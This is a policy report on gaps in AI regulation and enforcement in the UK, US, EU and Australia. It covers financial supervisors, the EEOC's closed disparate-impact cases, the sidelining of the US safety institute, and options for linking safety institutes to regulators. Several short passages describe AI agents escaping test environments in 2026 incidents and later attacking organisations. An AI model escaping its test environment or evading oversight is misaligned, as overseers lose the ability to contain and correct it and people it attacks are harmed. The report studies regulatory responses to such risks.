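The stress test covers less than the committee asked for, because the committee had asked about market shocks. The 2027 exercise will look at how banks and the wider sector would restore services after an AI-related disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A separate exercise in December 2026 concerns how the financial authorities would coordinate if several frontier AI incidents happened at once. Neither addresses the risk that trading agents will move markets together. If ten investment funds used agents built on the same model, all ten might respond to bad news by selling the same shares within seconds, which could turn a fall into a crash. The Bank is studying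 this kind of herding through simulations. It was also considering AI as the subject of its next exercise covering the whole financial system, but had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current system-wide exercise, on private markets, does include a fall in the value of AI companies.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has defended this order. He wrote in September that "regulation is not, in my view, the right place to start" and that understanding, testing and finding credible points of intervention had to come first, as quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. This is reasonable for a cyberattack that stops payments, because a rehearsal can expose weak points before anyone loses money, and people would notice if payments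 did stop. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from November, described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat because of frontier AI, and 88% of respondents to a survey of firms by the Bank and the FCA expected its cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

Regulators' waiting is harder to defend when customers can't see the harm. A woman who pays slightly too much for a loan because a model underrates part-time earnings won't know to tell the FCA, and exercises that simulate a payments failure won't detect the overcharge.

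### What the FCA found and did

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, describes what the regulator saw while supervising firms and helping them test AI. Some firms had put AI tools into use before deciding who was accountable for them. Staff had no clear way to raise emerging risks or challenge a decision, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Other firms assumed, without checking, that customers understood what an AI tool told them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists other poor practices, including automated services launched without enough testing and tools that excluded vulnerable customers by default.

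A tool that excludes vulnerable people by default could well breach the FCA's consumer duty. The FCA knows of conduct that may break this rule and has published advice. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the advice, by the FCA's own account, creates no new expectations. The FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI by early 2026, despite having a rule and knowing of possible breaches, and this is the best evidence of an enforcement gap in British finance.

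The lack of fines still does not prove that the FCA is neglecting its powers. Supervisors often get a firm to fix a problem privately, which outsiders would not see and customers may prefer to a fine three years later. Some of the FCA's evidence also came from firms that had volunteered for its live testing scheme. Fining them for what they revealed would quickly drive firms out of the scheme, and AISI has much the same difficulty with developers. These explanations will become less convincing over time. A firm that now launches an untested tool for vulnerable customers cannot claim it was not warned, and 86% of financial firms were using AI by autumn 2026. If the FCA responds to such cases with another round of examples, the Treasury Committee's criticism will look much stronger.

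Some weaknesses in financial protection are not the FCA's choice. According to The Paypers, 80% of people aged 18 to 40 with less investing experience have turned to AI for help with investing, but only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA has called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers and can press them to do so, but the problem is mostly a coverage gap as long as the law does not require those providers to have the FCA's permission to operate.

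### The growth duty

One explanation for regulators' reluctance to use their powers is that Parliament has also asked them to support the economy. Since 2017 many British regulators have had to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth. In 2023 Parliament gave the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness, and in 2025 it told the ICO to consider innovation and competition in its data protection work. Critics argue that these duties weaken regulators, because firms can present almost any rule or fine as harmful to growth.

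None of these duties lets a regulator ignore a clear breach. They are more likely to influence doubtful cases, where they may tilt the decision against acting. Suppose the FCA considers making 50 lenders test their credit models for unfair treatment of women, at £200,000 each. The lenders can show that the tests will cost them £10 million in total. The tests might stop 20,000 women from overpaying by £600 a year, a benefit of £12 million every year, but nobody can know that figure without running them. A regulator that must take account of growth therefore has to weigh a documented cost against a guess at the benefit.

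The ICO responds that protecting people and promoting growth need not conflict. That is plausible, since firms invest more readily when they know what the rules require, and customers are more willing to share data with companies they trust. Its record lends the argument some support. With its new duties in force, the ICO persuaded ten leading AI developers to change their practices and kept open an investigation into the company behind Grok.

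Breeden wrote that, given the Bank's statutory objectives, it wanted responsible adoption of AI to thrive and contribute to competitiveness and growth while the Bank safeguarded the financial system. Officials who encourage banks to use AI may be slow to penalise them. However, this is an argument from incentives, and an example of a regulator dropping a case for the sake of growth would make it much stronger.

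Ministers can also apply pressure more quickly by replacing a regulator's leaders. In January 2025, while urging regulators to do more for growth, the government pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority and made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, interim chair. Other regulators would have understood that ministers expected them to support growth, even without the growth duty.

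### The EEOC's closed cases

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing rules against disparate impact, the American version of indirect discrimination. It also made it government policy to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

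The administration's reason was that the doctrine causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results may choose people by race or sex to make the results equal. For example, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better and it expected other candidates to sue. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed. An employer that added points to every woman's score in an AI hiring tool could face a similar ruling.

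But the law doesn't require equal numbers. An employer can justify an unequal result, and the invented retailer could fix its tool by making it ignore career breaks for everyone, which treats men and women alike. Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The administration's objection is a respectable argument for amending that statute, but a president cannot do that alone.

The EEOC put the policy into effect within five months. On 15 September 2025 it told its staff to close, by 30 September, every pending complaint that rested solely on disparate impact, with limited exceptions. It would send the workers letters by 31 October allowing them to sue, and they would then have 90 days to find a lawyer and file, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) explains that the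 agency did not have to drop complaints that also contained other claims. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, thought it reasonably certain that the agency would no longer bring disparate-impact lawsuits itself.

This is an enforcement gap. The statute and the court decisions were the same on 1 October as in August, and the EEOC closed the complaints because of their legal theory, regardless of the evidence in each. AI hiring tools are particularly affected because they rarely contain an explicit rule against women or older people. The EEOC could still pursue a company like iTutorGroup, whose software rejected applicants above a set age, but it would probably not pursue the retailer.

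The agency also lost some of its ability to change course. According to Seyfarth Shaw, it eliminated the roles of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who are critical to cases about unintentional discrimination by hiring software, and withdrew its 2022 guidance on AI and disabled workers. A future chair could cancel the September memo quickly, but rebuilding a team that can analyse hiring algorithms might take years, and the team would have less data to work with if employers no longer have to keep it.

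### Credit and advertising

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against large lenders. In April 2025 its leaders told staff to pursue lending discrimination only where it was intentional and had identifiable victims, and not on statistics alone. This excludes most of the harm a credit model could do, because the people it underrates are hard to identify without statistics. The same month, the leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a legal fight.

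In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. One of them, from 2024, had warned employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply when they bought algorithmic scores of workers from outside companies. The bureau said that guidance should not impose obligations that had never gone through public consultation, and that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms. The withdrawal did not repeal any statute, so lenders still have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complicated their models are.

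In November 2025 the CFPB went further and proposed regulations stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, arguing that Congress did not include the wording about effects that appears in some other discrimination laws. The Act's text gives this argument some support, and courts can decide for themselves whether it is correct. But a lender could cite such a regulation against private plaintiffs, and would have less reason to check its model for unequal effects. The bureau's decision not to enforce could therefore become a coverage gap.

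The FTC's retreat was more selective. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review the previous administration's orders and investigations and to seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of a review-writing tool. But it kept pursuing companies for false claims about AI. In August 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate on general text. The agency's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is more ambitious than any of its earlier work on AI.

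The inquiry suggests that an agency can quickly become willing to act again if it keeps its staff and powers, but it does not show that the FTC is independent. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Its chair, Ferguson, leads this inquiry into the largest developers and is also involved in the president's AI policy through a role on the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Ferguson may learn things there that help the inquiry. But if the FTC drops the case or pursues it unusually hard, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so because of the evidence or the White House.

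### States and private lawsuits

State attorneys general have filled part of the gap. Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over disparate impact three months after Trump's order. Other states have their own laws on discrimination by hiring software. California's rules on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules two months later.

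A state can act only for its own residents or over conduct within its jurisdiction, so protection now depends much more on where a person lives. A national employer may meet the strictest state's standard everywhere because running one tool is simpler, or it may turn on the safeguards only where they are required, which is easy to do in software. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. General discrimination laws that apply to AI should be harder to challenge than laws written specifically about AI.

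Private plaintiffs can still use the disparate-impact rule, because neither the executive order nor the EEOC's memo changed the case law. Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is the main example. Most rejected applicants have little reason to sue. A successful disparate-impact claim under Title VII can bring lost pay, a court order and lawyers' fees, but not compensation for distress or punitive damages. Someone who missed a job paying $35,000 a year and found a similar one two months later has lost about $5,800, and the expert who analyses the hiring tool may charge several times that.

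Group lawsuits spread the cost of suing across thousands of applicants. But many employers require workers, and sometimes applicants, to take disputes individually to private arbitration. The Supreme Court has allowed this, but it has also ruled that such agreements do not bind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC can also demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins, which private lawyers cannot. Private cases are therefore at best a partial substitute for EEOC enforcement, and they work worst for people who never learn that software rejected them.

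### Whether a broader institute would be a safeguard

A safety institute with a broad remit probably would not have helped here. Even if CAISSI had been testing hiring and credit models for bias in 2025, its experience in 2026 makes it unlikely that it would have continued while the EEOC and the CFPB stepped back.

In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. In June administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The officials also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.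 The centre kept evaluating models internally.

By November the unit, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Congress had been asking since August why the unit's reports had stopped. Scale AI still published the chemistry test it had built with CAISSI, but the public lost the regular assessments of named models.

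There are good reasons for some of this. A report on how well a model attacks computer systems could help an attacker choose one. Some people also told AP that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Secrecy about bias would be much harder to justify, because learning that a hiring model underrates women doesn't make anyone more dangerous, although the model's developer might be embarrassed or sued.

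Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, which pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. A broader remit would not have protected those subjects from the same officials. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had already told NIST, CAISI's parent, to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main guide to managing AI risk, so bias testing would probably have been among the first things cut.

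CAISSI was also easier to silence than the EEOC. After the EEOC closed its files, Title VII remained, workers received letters entitling them to sue, and the states could carry on. CAISSI stopped publishing on an instruction that does not seem to have needed a vote, a consultation or a new law. Nobody else had its access to unreleased models, and no worker or customer had a right to its results. While a regulator loses cases under political pressure, an institute without statutory powers can lose almost all of its public function.

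The best argument for a broader institute is that it could publish findings before the pressure comes. If it had measured bias in widely used models in 2024, those results would still be available to the lawyers in Mobley's case and to the attorney general of Massachusetts, because reports are hard to withdraw once they are in circulation. But this benefit depends on publication, and AISI gives most of its detailed findings to developers in private.

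Ministers have treated AISI far better than the White House has treated CAISI. They gave it more money in October 2026, and it works with the Bank of England on the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability. But AISI's legal position is no stronger than CAISI's. A British minister who disliked its findings on bias could end its work on bias with a letter. If the findings came from the EHRC, the minister would have to cut its budget or wait to appoint more agreeable commissioners.

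## Ways to connect institutes and regulators

AISI helps Ofcom because officials at both bodies choose to talk to each other. The EHRC could not insist on the same help, and a minister could write a letter ending AISI's help to everyone. Committees of MPs and peers, researchers and foreign governments have proposed firmer connections, and the European Union has set one up.

A good connection between institutes and regulators would give someone power over harms that no institution now covers, and help regulators prove the harms already within their powers. It would also avoid making firms answer the same question twice and make it harder for regulators to leave their powers unused.

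| Design | Coverage | Capacity | Duplication | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow institute, voluntary cooperation (UK now) | No change | Helps regulators that already have experts | Low | No change |
| Technical body that works for regulators | No change | Largest gain | Falls, because regulators can share a test | Slight gain |
| Central oversight body and a statutory AISI | Largest gain of the British proposals | Needs many new specialists | Highest risk | Adds another enforcer |
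| Frontier regulator separate from AISI | Severe risks during development | AISI gains access, others gain little | Some risk between AISI and the regulator | Adds power to stop a release |
| EU split between the AI Office and national authorities | Developers, suppliers and deployers | 27 countries need staff | Moderate, with lead authorities | Strong powers, but key duties postponed |

Two cases show the differences. In one, the recruitment tool gives women lower scores, and the retailer, the software company or the Californian developer may be at fault. In the other, a developer refuses to let anyone test a model that may help people attack computer systems.

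### Voluntary cooperation

In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the government's position was that existing regulators would be "informed by the AISI findings" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*), but no law requires AISI to send them anything.

Developers' consent is no more reliable. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic on Mythos. By September AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, reportedly after a White House request, so it could lose access through no fault of its own.

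Burnham has since added political attention but no legal powers. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four "guardrails" for an international agreement next year, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. According to 10 Downing Street, people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and bad actors should be kept from using AI. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The cabinet committee might repair some of the damage done in July, when AISI and AI regulation were split between departments. But the guardrails are mostly about frontier developers and apply only loosely to problems such as a biased hiring tool.

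The United States could give its institute a firmer legal position while keeping the arrangement voluntary. A House bill of June 2026 would establish the institute, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, in law. That would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it by announcement, but would not by itself protect its findings. In the same month, White House officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments. To prevent that, Congress would have to require it to publish them or send its results to named regulators such as the FTC.

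The main objection to this design is that it needs too many people to agree. The developer has to give the institute access, the institute has to study the right subject, and the regulator has to act on the findings. A reasonable reply is that agreement can be faster than legislation. AISI was testing models within months of opening, whereas the British government proposed a regulator for online harms in 2019 and Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until 2023.

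Ministers could also improve the arrangement without legislation. AISI could sign an agreement with the ICO, Ofcom and the EHRC that sets out which failures it will report, how quickly, and what it must keep confidential. This would help regulators a little with capacity, but it would not give anyone power over the software company or help when a developer refuses access.

### A laboratory that works for regulators

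The Gradient Institute's 2023 submission to the Australian government, by McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, recommended a technical body whose expertise regulators could share. Regulators would choose the questions for such a body, whereas AISI chooses its own based on the severity of the risk and its ability to study it.

Suppose the EHRC is investigating the retailer and has obtained the list of applicants and the tool's settings. The technical body could run matched applications through the tool and compare the results with what happened to real applicants. It could then explain its method to a tribunal. The ICO might want to know how the tool uses personal data. It could rely on the same tests, so the software company would have to cooperate only once.

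This design would add more capacity than any other, but somebody would have to ration the help. Suppose the body has 30 specialists and each investigation takes three of them four months. It could complete 30 investigations a year, or two or three for each of Britain's 13 or so regulators with some responsibility for AI. If the body recovered its costs by charging £100,000 per specialist per year, each investigation would cost £100,000. Ten would take about 6% of the EHRC's budget but a negligible share of the FCA's. Charging would therefore favour rich regulators, while free help would create a queue, and somebody would have to decide which requests came first.

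A second weakness is that the body would only answer questions that a regulator asks. No regulator decides whether a warehouse worker deserved an automated warning, so perhaps nobody would send that software for testing. A regulator that had lost interest in a class of cases, as the EEOC did in 2025, would not send the software involved in them either. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting the body start its own inquiries and requiring it to publish the results. Claimants could then use the results even if the regulator did nothing, though publication would not give them a legal right they lacked.

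Ministers could build this body inside AISI, but statisticians, lawyers and people who know lending or recruitment would suit the work better than AISI's specialists in frontier models.

### A central oversight body

The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends creating a single, independent body, with its powers set out in an Act of Parliament, to oversee AI firms, monitor harms and be the central place to raise concerns. The body could write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It could also test systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam and colleagues.

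Every company in the supply chain would have a duty of due diligence, meaning it would have to look for unacceptable risks to human rights and take steps to prevent them. The duty would be heavier for companies with more influence over the system and for systems that could do more harm. The Californian developer might have to test its model for bias and disclose the results. The software company would have to test the finished tool, so it could no longer protect itself by never looking for bias. The retailer would have to monitor what happened to its applicants.

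The committee also wants people to be told when and how systems that can significantly affect them use AI. An applicant would then know that software had ranked her, and would have one place to send her complaint. This would help with harms that victims cannot see, which British law now handles worst.

Some uses would be banned outright. The committee's candidates include subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans, and a public consultation would settle the details. The list also includes developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence (Mondaq). Including that ban may be a mistake in drafting strategy, whatever its merits. A government might accept a duty to test hiring tools but refuse to prohibit a whole line of research, and putting both in one bill gives opponents of either a reason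 to delay the whole bill.

How the body would fit with existing regulators is less clear than its powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that nobody co-ordinates regulation of AI, which suggests a body working alongside the ICO and the EHRC. But in the committee's announcement, its chair, Alex Sobel, called for "a single AI regulator" that would set policy and enforce it. Without a clear rule on which regulator leads, a bank whose credit model underrates women could have to deal with the FCA, the EHRC, the ICO and the new body. Parliament could let existing regulators lead on how organisations use AI, and have the central body handle developers, suppliers and harms that nobody else covers.

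The main objection, from Ludlam and colleagues, is that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how different industries use AI, and could impose one approach on all of them. Understanding why HMRC's child benefit check failed did take local knowledge, but an inspector without that knowledge could still have demanded a trial on past cases. General expertise can be enough to find a fault, which someone with local knowledge can then explain.

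Companies also keep updating their systems, so a test before sale soon goes out of date, and the body would have to decide which changes call for another one. A small software company might never finish testing if it had to retest after every change. But if only a new model required a retest, the company could introduce bias by rewriting the old model's instructions without triggering another test. The body might sensibly require a retest after any change that noticeably alters who passes.

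A central body would help close enforcement gaps by adding an enforcer. If the EHRC was unwilling to pursue the retailer, the central body might pursue the software company. But if the central body took over other regulators' AI work, it would widen the gaps, because a government could stop the enforcement of AI law by appointing one reluctant chair. When the EEOC closed its disparate-impact complaints, American state attorneys general could carry on because their powers were separate from the EEOC's.

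The government replied to the committee after the 14 November deadline. Ministers committed to none of the main changes (an AI Bill, an oversight body and a statutory basis for AISI) and said only that they would keep the present framework under review (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). Sophie Sheldon, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, had told ITPro in September that pressure for a single legislative answer was growing whichever course the government chose.

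This is a retreat from the government's earlier position. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (Society for Computers & Law, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the government agreed with the Commons science committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing. Even then, the statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. It would probably have made the institute permanent without giving it any power to demand models from them.

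### A frontier regulator separate from AISI

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began from the risks of frontier models, and its November 2026 report reaches a different design. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, so companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.
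2. Public bodies have no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
4. Controls on training, testing and a developer's internal use of a model are too weak.
5. Developers of high-risk systems do not have to submit safety evidence for independent scrutiny before release.
6. Companies do not have to report incidents and near misses.
7. No public body can restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment.
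8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights.
9. Liability and routes to redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The gaps mostly concern what a developer does before or at release, except the gap in liability and redress, which is mainly about people whom AI has already harmed. Testing gets attention because several of the worst incidents in 2026 came from models that escaped test environments before any customer had used them.

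According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to prove their safety claims and give evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, use or safeguards would require a new assessment.

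This design is by far the strongest of the British proposals for dealing with a developer that refuses testing. The regulator could order access, which AISI can currently only request. AISI could then try to make the model carry out an attack, and the regulator could keep the model off the British market if the result exceeded a limit set by ministers.

One of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's two main reasons for keeping AISI out of enforcement is that voluntary cooperation and the ability to attract talent have made AISI's work possible. The committee wants the government to protect both. An engineer may explain a puzzling result more freely to a researcher than to someone who can ban the product. Legal access to models would reduce the need for goodwill but not remove it, because a court can order a company to hand over a model but cannot make its engineers helpful.

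The other reason is accountability. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants everyone affected to know who decides the limits and why, how a company can dispute a decision, and which body acts when a company breaks the rules. If AISI designed and ran a test and banned a model for failing it, a company disputing the test would have to appeal to the people who wrote it.

British aviation has a similar separation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and does not apportion blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, so a tester can be separate from the enforcer without having to rely on consent, contrary to what AISI's defenders sometimes imply.

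LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AISI is "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its technical expertise. This argument has some force, since a separate regulator would need people who can judge AISI's evidence and argue with a developer's experts, and it would probably recruit them from AISI. But it could manage with a small team if AISI kept doing the tests, much as the EHRC could use a few specialists to commission outside work. The committee's reasons seem stronger insofar as Britain still needs developers' help, which it will for some time.

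Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman made a similar proposal in their 2025 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They wanted a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Under a principle, a developer might have to keep the risk of a catastrophe low and show how it does so. A detailed rule might instead require a particular test that becomes obsolete within a year. The committee puts more weight on specific powers to stop things, but it also wants a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Both proposals would leave existing regulators in charge of how organisations use AI. Ritchie and colleagues would also update discrimination law, while the committee proposes a framework of digital rights with remedies for individuals.

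That framework matters for the recruitment tool because the frontier regulator would probably do little about it. The committee wants ministers to clarify who is responsible at each point in the AI supply chain, which could let regulators hold the software company responsible. Ministers could also count widespread discrimination as an unacceptable harm, and the frontier regulator could then ask developers about bias. If they listed only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the new regulator would have AISI's narrow remit plus the power to impose penalties, and the EHRC would be no better equipped.

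#### Australia's version

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce the standards. The parliamentary committee on AI then published 46 recommendations, including more money for the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

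Two of the committee's ideas address problems that Britain would also face. It wants evaluators to work inside developers with "employee-like access", and it suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of safety institutes. Australia might then accept an evaluation by AISI, so the developer would not have to repeat it.

The Australian committee also wants to extend "limited-use" protection. A regulator could not use information from a compulsory incident report to penalise the company that sent it, but could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. For example, if a developer reported that its agents had broken out of a test, the regulator could not fine it based on the report, but could do so if it found the same facts in records it obtained itself. This is a sensible compromise between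 learning from accidents and punishing them, though lawyers would dispute whether the regulator would have known where to look without the report.

#### The risk of losing the models

The British government's main objection, made by Reynolds, is that the country could lose access to American and Chinese models if it made testing compulsory. The committee accepts part of the premise, noting that companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A British regulator could keep a developer from selling access to a model in Britain, but could not stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training it. It would have even less influence over a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights, because users can copy them and run the model anywhere.

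Developers also want British customers, and a company that left Britain to avoid independent testing would face similar demands in the EU and, if the Australian government carries out its plans, in Australia. Ministers could further reduce the risk of developers leaving by accepting tests that trusted institutes abroad have already run. These are good answers to the fear of a general departure, but a developer might still release its best model in Britain a few months late, which could hurt the country's defences against cyberattacks.

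### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government could add a small part of this design to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025 and carried over into the next parliamentary session. The bill updates the 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as power and water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends those rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT.

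In May 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the government would change the bill in response to the vulnerabilities that new models can find. The minister answered that data centres were already in scope and the government would keep the matter under review (Westminster Brief). By October, ministers were considering using the bill to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. The business committee said it would assess the bill's protections in light of its own evidence on how companies test for safety and report incidents (UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

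As introduced, the bill lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. This is a strong power, but developing a frontier model does not make a company a regulated organisation. A developer could be regulated if it ran a large data centre in Britain, or if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier to an essential service. The direction would then concern the security of that service, so it would be an indirect way to stop the sale of a dangerous model. The power would not cover a developer that had neither a large British data centre nor an essential service as a customer.

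The bill as introduced did not establish AISI in law or give it a right of access to models, and the government's reply to the Joint Committee proposed no other way to do so. If ministers add incident reporting, its usefulness will depend on who must report. Hospitals and power companies would report after an AI agent had attacked them, whereas developers could report when the agent first escaped a test. That might be weeks earlier and might give AISI time to warn others.

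Neither version would reach the recruitment tool. A hiring system that works exactly as intended and rejects women unfairly has had no security incident.

### The European split

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, managing workers, lending to individuals and deciding who gets public benefits. Unlike AISI, the AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

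Developers of general-purpose models must document how they made and tested each model, and must give useful information to companies that build products on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Some open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties, but not for models in the most powerful group.

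The Act's most useful model for Britain is the way its enforcers share information. If the retailer were French, the software company would have to assess the recruitment tool before selling it and keep technical records, which the French authority could demand. If the authority could not finish its investigation without information about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office can use its own powers to get that information from the model's developer.

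National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also see the records that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the records are not enough to establish whether there was discrimination, these bodies can ask the supervising authority to organise a technical test. A French equality body would therefore have a legal way to get the kind of evidence that the EHRC has to buy, request as a favour or do without.

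The Act also covers several harms that fall between British regulators. Organisations must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, so the duty remains even if a manager approves each ranking. The high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or monitor and evaluate their performance. But the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. A simple program that times warehouse workers and proposes warnings for the slowest might not qualify, although it could treat them just as badly. The Gradient Institute saw this weakness in technology-specific rules, whereas technology-neutral law would apply either way.

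#### The duties that apply now

Much of this has yet to take effect. The bans have applied since February 2025 and include most uses of AI to infer emotions at work or in education. Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The Commission gained enforcement powers over those developers in August 2026, so it can now press OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents.

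The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The upstream part of the EU system is therefore operating before the part that deals with everyday discrimination, and the information route between them has barely been tested. Until the high-risk duties apply, a rejected applicant in France, like one in the UK, depends mainly on equality and data protection law.

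The AI Office's practical priorities also look a lot like AISI's. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on fundamental rights, but the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance names four risks they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must consider other risks too, but bias is not on the compulsory list. Legal power and a broad definition of harm have not been enough to make this upstream body concentrate on discrimination.

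Staffing could be the hardest part of enforcing the EU AI Act. Each of the 27 member states needs people who can examine hiring tools and credit models, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The Act limits duplication by generally making existing financial supervisors responsible for high-risk AI at banks. But a bank must still comply with data protection and consumer law, so it could end up assessing the same credit model under each.

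Critics object that the Act is too complicated and sorts systems into fixed categories that may become outdated. The delay supports them, since companies could not get the technical standards they needed in time. Defenders can answer that the standards would have taken years whenever the work began, and that postponing a duty is different from having none. Britain's 2023 arrangement was quicker to set up because it imposed no duties on companies in the middle of the supply chain, and three years later British equality law still imposes very few on them.
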